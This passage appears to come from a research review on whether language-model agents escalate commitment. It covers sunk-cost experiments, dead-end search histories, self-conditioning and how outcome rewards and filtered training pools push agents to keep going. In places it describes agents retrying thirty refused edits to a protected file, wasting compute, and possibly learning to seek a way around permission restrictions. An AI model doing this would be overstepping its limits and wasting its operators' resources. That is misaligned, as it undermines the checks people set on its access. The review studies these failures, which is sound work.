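The fourth study produced the result that looks most like human escalation. The prompt cast the model as a vice president of finance who had championed one division for more than twenty years. That division was declining while a competing one gained momentum. His stock options depended on the failing division, his job and reputation were at risk, and he was going through a divorce and paying for a child's college education. Over 2,000 trials, the model gave the failing division an average of 68.95% of a new $50 million budget.

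This study has no control condition. Barkett and colleagues compared the average allocation with an even split, which they treat as neutral, but nothing in the scenario makes 50% neutral. In the first study, the same model gave a failing division only about a quarter of the money, and the effect would be larger against that baseline. On the other hand, the stock options give even a rational executive a reason to favor the division, because they make its success worth more to him. He may be acting against his company's interests without committing the sunk-cost fallacy.

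The 2,000 trials also provide less evidence than separate decisions by 2,000 people would. The lower quartile and the median are both 64.61%, and the upper quartile equals the maximum, 83.60%, so at least half of the answers are one of those two numbers. This looks like one model repeating a couple of answers.

The study also cannot distinguish escalation from role-play. The prompt asked the model to weigh the choice as a leader confronting sunk costs, reputation and his professional identity. A model that predicts what that leader would do is following its instructions. The same model might recommend the opposite if asked to advise him.

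A character description can overwhelm whatever else an experiment varies. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, a study of classic psychology experiments run on language models, tested whether a small favor makes a model more willing to grant a demanding request. The model agreed every time when one added sentence described it as warm and cooperative, and almost never when the sentence described it as skeptical and independent. The favor made no difference in either case.

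Two changes to the executive's biography would help show why the model favors the failing division. One version would tie his stock options to the rising division, and another would say that a colleague had championed the failing one. If the model still gave most of the money to the failing division in the second version, the executive's own commitment couldn't be the explanation.

Even without those controls, the result is somewhat relevant to the inheritance hypothesis. It suggests that o4-mini has learned what human escalation looks like and can produce it when a prompt calls for it. The hypothesis requires this, but it also claims that the same learned pattern drives agents on ordinary tasks, such as repairing a nightly backup, where no prompt asks them to play a desperate executive with stock options and a child at college.

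### Recognizing a famous experiment

Barkett and colleagues kept Staw's dates, 1967 and 1972, and the names of his two divisions, so a model trained on psychology textbooks may recognize the case. It could then reproduce the famous result or give the answer a lecturer on sunk costs would want. Neither answer would show how the model treats past investment in an unfamiliar setting.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, published in September 2026, tries to detect this kind of recognition by varying two features of each test. The prompt either names the experiment or presents the same task as routine work. The task is either the textbook version or a new version with the same structure and invented content. If an effect appears only in the textbook version, the model has probably memorized it. If an effect appears only when the prompt names the experiment, the model may be producing the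 behavior it associates with that name.

The method works well for testing conformity. In Solomon Asch's experiment, actors all give the same wrong answer to an easy question about the length of a line, and about a third of real participants go along with them. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120B never conformed unless the prompt named the experiment. When it did, the model conformed in 83.3% of textbook trials and 39.2% of trials with invented content. In those conforming answers, it stated the correct length before giving the group's wrong answer.

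Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, showed the pattern expected from memorization. When the prompt named the experiment and added a cooperative character, the model conformed in 46.2% of textbook trials but only 3.8% of trials with invented content.

In the sunk cost test, gpt-oss-120B decided whether to continue a project, with or without a sentence about money already invested. The score is the difference in how often the model continued with and without that sentence. The test had twelve conditions of 160 responses each, combining two kinds of label, two kinds of content and three choices of character (cooperative, skeptical or none). The difference was exactly zero in nine conditions and never more than 1.9 percentage points in either direction. The study puts the human effect at about 35 points, though that figure summarizes varied research. It also cites a 2026 battery of tests by Pagliaro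 that found weak to negligible sunk cost effects in all eight models tested.

Naming the experiment could therefore produce human-like conformity in this model but not a human-like sunk cost effect. The model showed no such effect even on invented projects, which had no famous answer to remember. This rules out one simple explanation of the null result, that the model memorized the correct answers to famous cases and would make the error on unfamiliar ones.

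It doesn't rule out that the model recognizes the general type of problem. Any story about whether to continue after money has been spent resembles an exercise on sunk costs, even if every detail is new. The names of the experiments may also affect the model differently. "Asch conformity experiment" indicates what participants did, while "sunk cost" usually appears in text next to advice to ignore it. Telling the model that it was in some other experiment would help separate these possibilities, which the study lists as future work.

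A second limitation is that the test made stopping too easy. Its scenarios state outright that continuing has poor prospects and that abandoning the project is more cost-effective. When the correct answer is that obvious, even a substantial bias might not change the choice. Suppose past investment multiplies a model's odds of continuing by 4.5, the figure Bogdanov and colleagues found in their laboratory group. If the model would otherwise continue 50% of the time, this raises the rate to

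4.5 / (4.5 + 1) ≈ 82%.

If the model would otherwise continue 0.1% of the time, the same bias raises the rate to about 0.45%. That is less than one response in 160, so the test could easily miss the effect.

People do escalate even when the facts are discouraging, as Arkes and Blumer's airline question shows, so the model does differ from people here. But that difference doesn't show that past spending has no influence on the model. A more sensitive test would adjust the stated odds of success until the model continued about half the time, and only then add the earlier investment. It would also use many scenarios, whereas the sunk cost test used one textbook scenario and one invented one, with only one model.

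### The 2024 battery

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on the 30-bias benchmark that Itzhak and colleagues later reused. They concluded that every bias, including escalation of commitment, appeared in at least some models.

Their escalation test describes a past decision and presents evidence that it should have gone the other way. The model then rates how strongly it intends to change the decision, from 0% to 100%. In one version the model made the decision, and in the other someone else did. Like Staw's experiment, the test therefore measures the responsibility effect, not the sunk cost effect.

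GPT-4o scored 0.12, slightly in the human direction. A model would get about that score if it were 80% inclined to reverse another person's decision and 70% inclined to reverse its own, since (80 − 70) / 80 = 0.125. GPT-4o scored 0.60 for anchoring and 0.48 for framing on the same scale, so escalation was one of its milder biases. Its escalation score is also only slightly above 0.088, which Itzhak and colleagues later treated as indistinguishable from no bias. Their near-zero escalation scores for OLMo and T5 come from the same test, so they also measure the effect of responsibility, not past spending.

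Later work can blur this distinction. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reuses the 2024 questions and describes them as covering sunk cost, which isn't one of the 30 biases. It reports the judgment questions as a pooled result for three models, so its figures can't fill the gap.

The battery's closest test to a sunk cost question is on mental accounting, the habit of treating money differently depending on what it was for. The model has lost either an investment or the same sum on something unrelated, and it decides whether to make the investment. People are less willing to pay again for something they have just lost, such as a theater ticket. Malberg and colleagues gave GPT-4o a score of 0.74 on this test. An unrecoverable loss evidently could affect a tuned model's choice in 2024, but the human tendency in this test is the opposite of escalation.

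These scores come from an August 2024 model and are mainly of historical interest. They do show that related tests of the same model can give very different results, so a single answer to whether models escalate is likely to be misleading.

### Filling fishing nets

In a written case, the model makes one decision. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) includes a test in which the model has to decide again on every turn. The test comes from an earlier study of goal commitment in people.

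The player earns a point for each fishing net filled with a single kind of animal. Each turn, the player gets offers of some crabs, some octopuses and some fish, and accepts one of the three. Accepting the kind already in the net adds to it, while accepting a different kind empties the net and starts again with the new offer. The number of each animal offered drifts over time and occasionally jumps, so a player who has half filled a net with crabs may do better by throwing them out and collecting fish.

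The crabs already in the net reduce the work that remains, unlike money spent on a doomed plane, so a good player should count them. Molinaro and colleagues account for this with a model that searches through possible future turns and calculates how much the player would gain by abandoning the current animal. The indifference point is the gain at which the player is equally likely to stay or switch. It is zero for a perfect player, because any gain is worth taking. A positive number means that the player persists too long, and a negative number means that the player switches too soon.

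| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled | Picked the best alternative when leaving a worse goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Too few switches to calculate | Fewer than people | Too few switches to calculate |

Each model played 40 games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed animals in only 10 of them, and only once in each. The order of the offers changed at random every turn, so Claude wasn't just picking the first item on the list. GPT-5 also persisted significantly longer than people and filled fewer nets as a result. Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro were close to the human level of persistence.

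These results complicate the findings from the written cases, because tuned models sometimes persist when stopping would be the better choice. The reason is much less clear. An indifference point above zero could come from attachment to past effort, but it could also come from failing to look ahead, missing a jump in the offers, or simply tending to repeat the last choice.

The same study's main experiment provides evidence for repetition. Models chose which of six potions to brew and tried to find its recipe, and they could switch potions at any time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the same potion as on the previous turn 93% of the time, although its recipes were right on only 7% of turns. People repeated their choice 54% of the time. Switching after a failed recipe loses no progress, so this repetition doesn't require attachment to accumulated progress. The same tendency may explain Claude's fixed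 choices in the fishing game. GPT-5 also repeated its choice 93% of the time, but it had good reason to, since it usually had a working recipe.

The models that resemble people aren't strong evidence of inheritance either. Qwen3 32B was about as persistent as people but filled fewer nets and chose worse alternatives, which suggests it played worse in general. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched people on all three measures, but the original human data was public, and Molinaro and colleagues can't rule out that Google trained the model on it.

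Centaur is a model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments to predict what people do. It switched too early, which suggests that training on human data isn't enough to instill human persistence. But it also often failed to name any of the available options, so its early switching may be little more than noise.

Molinaro and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning effort in their main experiment. If they used the same setting for the nets, its persistence there may partly reflect how little it reasoned before each move. Barkett tested a different model, the reasoning model o4-mini, so the two studies don't show that the same model does well in written scenarios but badly in a game.

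The game could test for sunk cost if the experimenter gave the model a half-full net and varied how it had been filled. In one version the model would have filled it over ten turns, and in the other it would have received it as a gift. The remaining work and the coming offers would be identical, so any extra persistence with the net it filled itself would come from past effort.

### From a written case to a long task

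The null results count against a simple version of the inheritance hypothesis, in which a tuned model is more likely to continue whenever it reads about past spending. On the evidence so far, o4-mini and gpt-oss-120B don't do that in short business cases. The training-pressure hypothesis correctly predicted no difference, but this is weak support for it, because any account on which the bias is absent predicts the same thing, and a management question with two answers gives no reward for finishing a task.

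A null result from a written case is much weaker evidence about an agent that has tried thirty times to edit a protected file. A model reading a written case learns that the project is failing, sees the alternatives and has to choose one. The agent sees a series of error messages. It has to recognize from them that the method can't work, and nobody asks it after each failure whether it would like to stop.

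This can produce over-persistence without any error about past investment. Suppose an agent decides correctly every time it considers stopping, but considers it on only a fraction *q* of its steps. Once stopping is the right choice, the agent will take 1/*q* steps on average to stop, or thirty steps if *q* is one in thirty. It would answer every written case in this section perfectly and still waste a night's computing on the backup job. Past effort would not affect its chance of stopping, which would be the same after two failures as after twenty.

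Conversely, an agent might consider stopping after every failure but give its own earlier attempts too much weight, because they fill most of the text it is working from. A written case that mentions $10 million in one sentence doesn't reproduce that situation, so a model could pass the case and still fail as an agent. That failure would look much more like human escalation.

Testing the same model on the same facts in three forms would help tell these agents apart. The first is a short written case about a blocked repair. The second is the full record of thirty failed attempts, followed by a direct question about whether to continue. The third is the live task, where the model can stop but isn't asked whether it should. A model that answers well in the first two forms but keeps going in the third evaluates whether to stop only when prompted. A model that goes wrong only when the full record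 is present is affected by the record itself, either by the failures in it or by its length.

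## How an agent's failed work affects its next choice

An agent's context, the text a model reads before each step, holds every earlier search and command and their results. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested whether a record of failed work changes what an agent does next. It did in eight of the nine models they could fully test, but telling the agent that the work was its own made no detectable difference. By contrast, the written cases in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* produced no sunk cost effect.

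### The Norwick Trials

For this experiment, Xiao and Yu used a program to generate 200 small fictional worlds. Each world is a set of 19 to 29 documents, most of them under 20 words, about invented people and organizations, so a model can't answer from memory. The agent can run a keyword search, which returns up to three documents, or open one document in full. It can use these tools 12 times in total before it has to answer.

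In one world, the question is "Which organization was founded by the curator of the Norwick Trials?" Four documents lead to the answer, Cobalt Laboratories. According to the first two, the curator came from the Halcyon Observatory delegation, and Dagny Hollman led that delegation and was the curator. The other two record that Hollman left in 1951 to start an organization in Harrowgate, and that Cobalt Laboratories opened there that year with Hollman as founding director. A separate set of documents leads from the organizing committee to Ilsa Kalvane and then to Meridian Analytics, but never to the answer.

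Before the agent started, Xiao and Yu inserted up to ten invented steps into its context, in the same format as its own tool calls. In the dead-end history, the agent appears to have searched for the organizing committee, then for Kalvane's biography, and so on down the wrong path. The neutral history also contains ten searches with three results each and is within 5% of the same length, but its searches concern unrelated people and organizations. In a final message, Xiao and Yu asked the agent to continue from where it left off and answer the question.

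The inserted steps don't count toward the 12 tool calls, so every agent has the same number left. An agent counts as having switched if at least one of its own searches returns mostly documents from the productive route. The experiment therefore measures whether agents change method rather than whether they give up the task.

### Separating length from failure

Let *p*₀, *p*N and *p*D be the switching rates with no history, a neutral history and a dead-end history. The total effect of the dead-end history then splits into two parts:

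*p*₀ − *p*D = (*p*₀ − *p*N) + (*p*N − *p*D).

A dead-end history can affect switching through its length and through the dead end itself. Qwen3-Next, an open-weight model from Alibaba, switched in 100% of worlds with no history, 87% with a neutral history and 23.5% with a dead-end history. The neutral history accounts for 13 points of the 76.5-point drop, and the dead end accounts for the other 63.5. The 13 points may not be due to length alone, since the neutral history also records ten pointless searches.

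All nine models switched every time when they had no history.

| Model | Switched after neutral history | Switched after dead-end history | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 87% | 23.5% | 63.5 |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 82.6% | 17.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 85.0% | 15.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 92.0% | 8.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 93.3% | 6.7 |
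| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95.0% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 96.4% | 3.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.0 |

A tenth model, Claude Fable 5, is missing because its safety layer blocked the invented tool histories.

Qwen3-Next is an outlier, and without it the typical effect is modest. But the measure would count an agent as having switched even if it made eleven useless searches on the committee before one productive search, so the table may understate how much time agents wasted on the dead end.

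The measure could also be wrong in the other direction. In the Norwick world, the first page of dead-end results lists the document about the Halcyon Observatory delegation, which belongs to the productive route. An agent could open that document without searching for it, and opening a document doesn't count as a switch. The neutral history contains no documents from that route, so some of the difference between the two histories might come from useful information in the dead-end one.

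Qwen3-Next's switching rate had already dropped sharply after two dead-end steps. Two steps is a very small investment, so attachment to accumulated effort is a less natural explanation for the largest effect in the study.

### Whose work it was

To test for a responsibility effect, Xiao and Yu rewrote the dead-end steps as a list of notes in the user's message. One version presented them as the agent's own earlier work, and the other as a previous assistant's notes. If agents responded like Staw's students, they would switch less often when the failed work was their own.

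None of the ten models tested, including Fable 5, showed a detectable difference in how often it switched when the failed work was its own rather than someone else's. For eight of them, the results were precise enough to rule out an effect larger than 5 points in either direction. The other two, GLM-5 and Qwen3-Next, leaned toward switching less often when the work was someone else's, which is the opposite of how people behave. The difference for Qwen3-Next was 8 points and narrowly missed statistical significance.

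Escalation of commitment is made up of two effects, and agents seem to show only one. Failed work holds agents back, which looks like a sunk cost effect, but they don't seem to defend a decision because they made it. A company can sometimes rescue a failing project by replacing the manager who started it. If this result is right, handing a stuck task to a new agent along with the old agent's notes would not help in the same way.

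However, the models may have switched too often for the label to matter, which weakens this result. For Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference between the labels is exactly zero, with a 95% confidence interval of −1.9 to 1.9 points. The same interval appears elsewhere in the results where a model switched in every world under both conditions, so these three models probably switched every time they read the notes, under either label.

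Opus 5 failed to switch in 15% of worlds when the dead end appeared as its own tool calls. If it always switched after reading notes about the same dead end in a user's message, then the form of the record mattered even though the label didn't. But the notes are also shorter than the full record, so this comparison can't show which change was responsible.

Agents may also blur the distinction the labels are meant to draw. *XYEval* (2026) reports that coding agents often restate a user's misleading advice as their own idea, with phrases such as "I think". An agent that does this might also treat a previous assistant's plan as its own after a step or two.

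### Continuing the pattern

One explanation of the dead-end effect is that pretraining on next-word prediction makes a model likely to continue a record of ten searches about an organizing committee with an eleventh. This explanation doesn't involve investment or responsibility.

The best evidence that models continue their own failures in this way comes from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each common word. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning. All but the smallest models almost always got the first turn right, but accuracy fell as the turns went on.

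To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's past answers was wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. When the record was entirely correct, any decline from the first turn had to come from length. Accuracy fell further as they added errors to the record, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after 100 turns with a correct record but still got worse when it contained errors. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that models could keep an accurate count over a long task when each turn only added one, so the decline also depends on how hard each step is.

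Both experiments compare a bad record with a harmless one of the same length, but they measure different behaviors. Sinha's models made new mistakes after old ones, while Xiao and Yu's agents kept pursuing a line of inquiry. The effect in Sinha's models, called self-conditioning, shows that past failure can cause more failure without anything like escalation, since it is implausible that a model adds two numbers incorrectly because it feels committed to its earlier errors.

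Pattern continuation would explain why the labels made no difference, and perhaps why Opus 5 did better when the dead end appeared as notes. But it doesn't explain the results with the neutral history, which is also a pattern of useless searches, because eight of the nine models dropped that pattern in every world. If the models were continuing a pattern, they were staying on the topic of the earlier searches and not just making more useless ones.

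If this explanation is right, the inheritance hypothesis needs to be revised, because the tendency would come from pretraining but not from human escalation. Most documents stay on their subject, so a model could learn to continue a line of inquiry even from text whose writers never kept investing in a failing effort.

Sinha and colleagues also found that Qwen3 thinking models, which reason at length before answering, did not self-condition, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Removing the earlier turns from the context helped models without this kind of reasoning, but asking them to check their own work did not fully solve the problem. Xiao and Yu tested the Instruct version of Qwen3-Next, which has no thinking mode, and that could be one reason for its large effect. Testing the thinking version on the same worlds would help settle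 the question.

### Earlier searches as evidence

The agents might instead have had a reason to continue. A searcher who looks into the organizing committee ten times presumably thinks it is promising, and an agent that trusts the searcher would give the committee some weight. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that models are influenced by where information seems to come from. All nine models tested on arithmetic accepted the same wrong answer more often when the prompt attributed it to a tool instead of a user, though they had no way to check that a tool had produced it.

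But the searches are also evidence against the committee, because they failed. Suppose the agent starts out thinking that the answer is equally likely to lie on either route. Suppose also that ten searches on the right route would find a connection 80% of the time. After ten searches without one, the chance that the committee is the right route is

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%.

An agent that reasoned this way would leave the committee. To justify staying, it would have to trust the earlier choice of route more than what the searches found.

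Xiao and Yu's agents may not have known that the searches had failed. The inserted steps are all searches, with no opened documents or error messages, and nothing in them rules out a connection between Meridian Analytics and the Norwick Trials. Thirty refused edits to a protected file are much clearer evidence of failure. The experimenters know that continuing in the Norwick world is a mistake, but it is less obviously over-persistence given what the agent knows.

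The user's final message, "Continue your investigation from where you left off", makes the result even harder to interpret, because an agent that goes on researching Ilsa Kalvane may be following instructions. The neutral history doesn't control for this, because it contains no line of inquiry to resume. A version in which the user asked the agent to answer the question by any route would show how much of the effect comes from following instructions.

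### Defending an earlier answer

Self-justification predicts that a model will stick with its own past choices more than with someone else's. Xiao and Yu didn't find this, but several studies of models answering questions did.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models which of two numbers was a city's latitude. They then asked again, adding advice from a fictional second model with a stated accuracy. Sometimes the first answer was visible in the context, and sometimes it was replaced with "xx". Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google, changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. When the advice contained no new information, the model never changed a visible answer. Its confidence was well calibrated when the answer was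 hidden, but about 21 points too high when it was visible.

Kumaran and colleagues then told the model that the visible answer came from another model of similar size. The effect disappeared, with the model changing its answer 33.2% of the time when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. This is an ownership effect that simple copying can't explain. In a separate test, they asked which of two numbers was even and replaced the model's correct answer with the wrong one. The model corrected it 74.5% of the time.

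Choice-supportive bias is the tendency to favor an option after choosing it. *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (2025) cites research that links this bias to escalation of commitment in people. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a model may treat its earlier answer as a substitute for the evidence that produced it. If so, a model could favor an answer because it was its own, without any need to justify itself.

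*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) found a similar effect in versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma. Relabeling another model's response as the model's own earlier response, without changing a word, multiplied the odds of the model choosing that response's answer by 2.1 to 3.7. A model evenly split between two answers would then choose the relabeled response's answer 68% to 79% of the time. Moving the response elsewhere in the prompt had about one-fortieth of the effect.

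The ownership effect is weaker in newer models. *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas and recorded each model's position on a seven-point scale. It then told each model that the model itself, the user or another AI had previously taken a different position. GPT-4o, released in 2024, moved to that position 91% of the time when it was attributed to GPT-4o itself, 44% when it was attributed to the user and 17% when it was attributed to another AI. In the five newer models, the gap between the rates for the model itself and for another AI was 5 to 27 percentage points. The word "your" in "your previous answer" accounted for most of the effect.

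Wang and Koch also argued against the planted position once a model had adopted it. Most models held on to it in 26% to 47% of cases, but whose position it was supposed to be no longer mattered. In GPT-4o, the three rates were within a point of each other, at about 24%. This suggests that ownership affects whether a model adopts a position more than whether it defends one. However, the comparison includes only cases where the model had already adopted the position. GPT-4o rarely adopted another AI's position, and the ones it did adopt may have been unusually convincing, which could hide an effect of ownership on whether it defends a position.

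These findings are compatible with Xiao and Yu's null result. Most of the agents Xiao and Yu tested are recent models, in which a label probably has less effect. The type of label may also matter. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models judge work more leniently when it appears in their own earlier turn, but not when they are merely told in the prompt that they wrote it. Xiao and Yu's labels were statements of this kind. A better test would put identical dead-end searches either in the agent's own turns or in an equally long transcript of another agent's work.

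It may also matter that a search query, unlike a stated answer, gives the agent no position to defend. Another of Xiao and Yu's experiments suggests that even a stated guess does little harm. Asking agents to state a hypothesis before searching changed their accuracy by between −6.0 and 9.5 points, and the only statistically clear change was an improvement. A wrong guess from the user lowered accuracy by as much as 43.5 points, though the comparison is uneven because some of the agents' own guesses were presumably right.

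### When the agent does the failed work itself

The main limitation of the dead-end experiment is that the agents never did the failed work themselves. Xiao and Yu also ran an exploratory version without inserted steps. They rigged the results of the agent's first five searches to favor the dead end, then counted how often the agent switched on a later search.

Opus 5 is the most useful case because it went on to a sixth search in 199 of 200 worlds. It switched in 85% of all worlds, the same rate as after ten inserted steps, so doing the work doesn't seem to have made the effect much stronger, at least for this model. However, this experiment had no neutral condition, and the agent had fewer tool calls left than in the main experiment.

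Most other models often stopped before a sixth search. Qwen3-Next, the model with the largest dead-end effect, reached a sixth search in only 25 of 200 worlds, so it usually didn't keep searching when it had done the work itself. It switched in 24 of those 25 worlds, but we can't compare that with its 23.5% rate after inserted steps, because the trials that continued may have been unusual.

The worlds are also much simpler than most real tasks. The documents are a sentence or two long, the search tool only matches keywords, and changing direction takes a single query. A coding agent that abandons its approach may have to discard working code that took hours to write, so it has better reasons to continue than an agent in these worlds, but also more opportunity to persist without good reason.

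The experiment also does not show which stage of training produced the effect, since all ten models had finished post-training. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may weaken self-conditioning by training models to succeed at a task instead of continuing the text in front of them. If so, outcome-based reinforcement learning could reduce this kind of persistence even if it creates another. But their thinking models' context also left out the reasoning from earlier turns, which could explain the improvement just as well. Separating the two explanations would require testing the same model before and after reinforcement learning, with the same record in its context each time.

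## How outcome rewards value continuing and stopping

If outcome-based reinforcement learning creates a pressure to continue, it should be possible to derive that pressure from the reward. Let a finished task earn a reward of 1. Let *p* be the chance that the agent eventually succeeds if it carries on, *k* the expected cost of the further effort in the same units, and *s* the reward for a justified stop. Continuing pays when

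*p* − *k* > *s*.

This is the economist's rule of deciding on the margin, with the value of success set to 1. For the engineer with the blocked backup job, *k* is above zero because thirty more attempts use computing time, and *s* is above zero because an accurate report that the job needs someone else's permission is useful. In the simplest form of outcome-based training, both are zero, so any positive *p* favors continuing.

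| *p* | *k* | *s* | Value of continuing | Value of stopping | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | Continue |
| 0.03 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.02 | 0 | Stop |
| 0.03 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.1 | Stop |

The task is equally hopeless in all three rows, and only the reward differs. A small penalty for effort or a small reward for stopping is enough to change the better choice from continuing to stopping.

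*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this rule for models that reason at length before answering. It adds an action that ends the answer early for a fixed reward. A model with accurate estimates of its chances of success never does worse, on average, by stopping early whenever the expected reward from continuing is below the fixed reward.

They also tested the rule, using a small network that estimates the chance of success from the model's internal state. On olympiad mathematics problems, Phi-3 was right 16% of the time when it answered everything. When the rule withheld 90% of the answers, 64% of the remaining ones were right, compared with 34% for simpler ways of choosing which answers to withhold. So the model's internal state contained some information about *p*, even though the model would have kept going without the rule.

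The value of continuing has to include the option of stopping later. Suppose stopping earns 0.1, and a diagnostic command that costs 0.01 has a 5% chance of revealing an easy fix. The simple comparison favors stopping, since 0.05 − 0.01 is less than 0.1. But the agent can still stop after a bad result, so running the command is worth

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.135,

and the agent should run it. An agent that makes one cheap check on a doubtful task is therefore not over-persisting.

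### Why this is not a sunk cost effect

Past investment does not appear in the inequality, just as it does not appear in the economist's rule. A model that learned to persist because stopping earned nothing would be responding to future reward, even if its behavior looked wasteful to the engineer.

The two can still be hard to tell apart, because an agent near the end of a task usually has a higher *p* and a lower *k*. Suppose a task has ten stages, each with a 90% chance of success, and one failure ends the task. Attempting a stage subtracts 0.06 from the reward. At the start, *p* is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and *k* is about 0.39, so the agent should not begin. After eight stages, *p* is 0.81 and *k* is about 0.11, so it should continue. A plot of willingness to continue against work already done would rise, as it would with sunk cost, even though the agent ignores past work.

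### What a model learns from a group of attempts

A model in training does not solve this inequality, but learns from the scores of its attempts. A common algorithm for agents, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the results. If attempt *i* earns *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ).

The algorithm makes the actions in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

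Suppose a model makes eight attempts at an impossible task, and a plain outcome reward gives each one zero. The mean reward is zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, even if two attempts ended with an accurate report and the other six ran on for hundreds of useless steps. *My FAULT* (2026) notes more generally that outcomes provide no training signal when every attempt in a group has the same outcome.

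Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, confirmed this experimentally. They trained a small model to find paths through a network, a task too hard for it to solve even once. Its success rate stayed at zero, even with two methods that reward individual steps, because those methods also need some successful attempts. The model learned the hard version only after they added easier networks to the training set.

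Now suppose the developer gives a reward of 0.2 for an honest stop, and two of the eight attempts on the impossible task end that way. The mean reward is 0.05. The two attempts that stopped have an advantage of +0.15 and the other six have −0.05, so training makes stopping more likely.

Many implementations also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does. The advantages then become about +1.73 for stopping and −0.58 for continuing. They would be the same if a stop earned 0.02 instead of 0.2, because the division cancels the size of the reward. On tasks that always fail, even a very small reward for stopping would therefore be enough to favor it.

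The size of the reward for stopping matters on tasks that the model sometimes solves. Suppose two attempts succeed, two stop for 0.2 and four fail. Two of the six attempts that continued succeeded, so the average reward for continuing was 0.33 and training favors it. If only one had succeeded and five had failed, the average would have been 0.17 and training would favor stopping. The group comparison thus reproduces the inequality, using the other attempts to estimate *p*. This assumes that all eight attempts reached the decision in similar circumstances.

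When success is rare, the signal is also uneven. If each of *n* attempts succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Pu and colleagues calculate that when 5% of attempts succeed, 34% of groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures, compared with 81% of groups of 32. If one attempt in a group of eight succeeds, its standardized advantage is about +2.65, and each failure's is about −0.38. If the successful attempt involved thirty failed tries before the one that worked, training strongly reinforces trying that long, and the many groups in which every attempt failed do nothing to offset this.

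### Training pools without impossible tasks

Running an agent through hundreds of steps is expensive, so developers have a good reason to remove tasks whose attempts would all score the same. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) gives this reason for sampling each question several times before training and keeping only questions with a pass rate in a chosen range. With this filtering, a model may see almost no impossible tasks in training and learn the wrong starting estimate of how often tasks can be solved.

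Suppose a solvable task resists each attempt with probability 0.8, while an impossible one always does. Ten failures in a row on a solvable task have a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107. If 98% of tasks are solvable, the chance that this one is solvable after ten failures is

(0.98 × 0.107) / (0.98 × 0.107 + 0.02) ≈ 84%.

If only 70% of tasks are solvable, the same ten failures leave a 20% chance that the task is solvable. The next attempt then has about a 4% chance of working, compared with about 17% when 98% of tasks are solvable. If each attempt reduces the reward by 0.05 and stopping earns nothing, an agent should try an eleventh time in the 98% case and stop in the 70% case. A model trained where 98% of tasks are solvable and used where only 70% are would continue too long, even if it updated perfectly on its failures.

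A wrong prior of this kind can't explain why a model would keep trying indefinitely. After thirty failures, its estimate that the task is solvable falls from 98% to about 6%, and another attempt is no longer worth 0.05. Only a model that had learned that every task is solvable would never lower its estimate.

Thirty permission errors are also much stronger evidence than thirty failures of an unreliable method, but a model has to learn this. If every task in the pool has a solution, then every training task that produces a permission error can still be finished, so a model could learn to look for a way around the restriction.

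Published training reports describe heavy filtering:

- *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes cutting several million tasks to nearly one million, and excludes tasks on which all or most attempts score zero.
- *LEGO-RL* (2026) began with 36,884 candidate coding tasks. After an initial screening, its developers kept the 2,699 that a model solved one, two or three times in four.
- *ProgAgent* (2026) reports keeping 215 of 250 tasks. Each had to have at least one success in eight attempts at every one of four sizes.
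- *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes filtering a pool of 14,399 environments to remove flawed ones and those that a capable reference agent could not solve.

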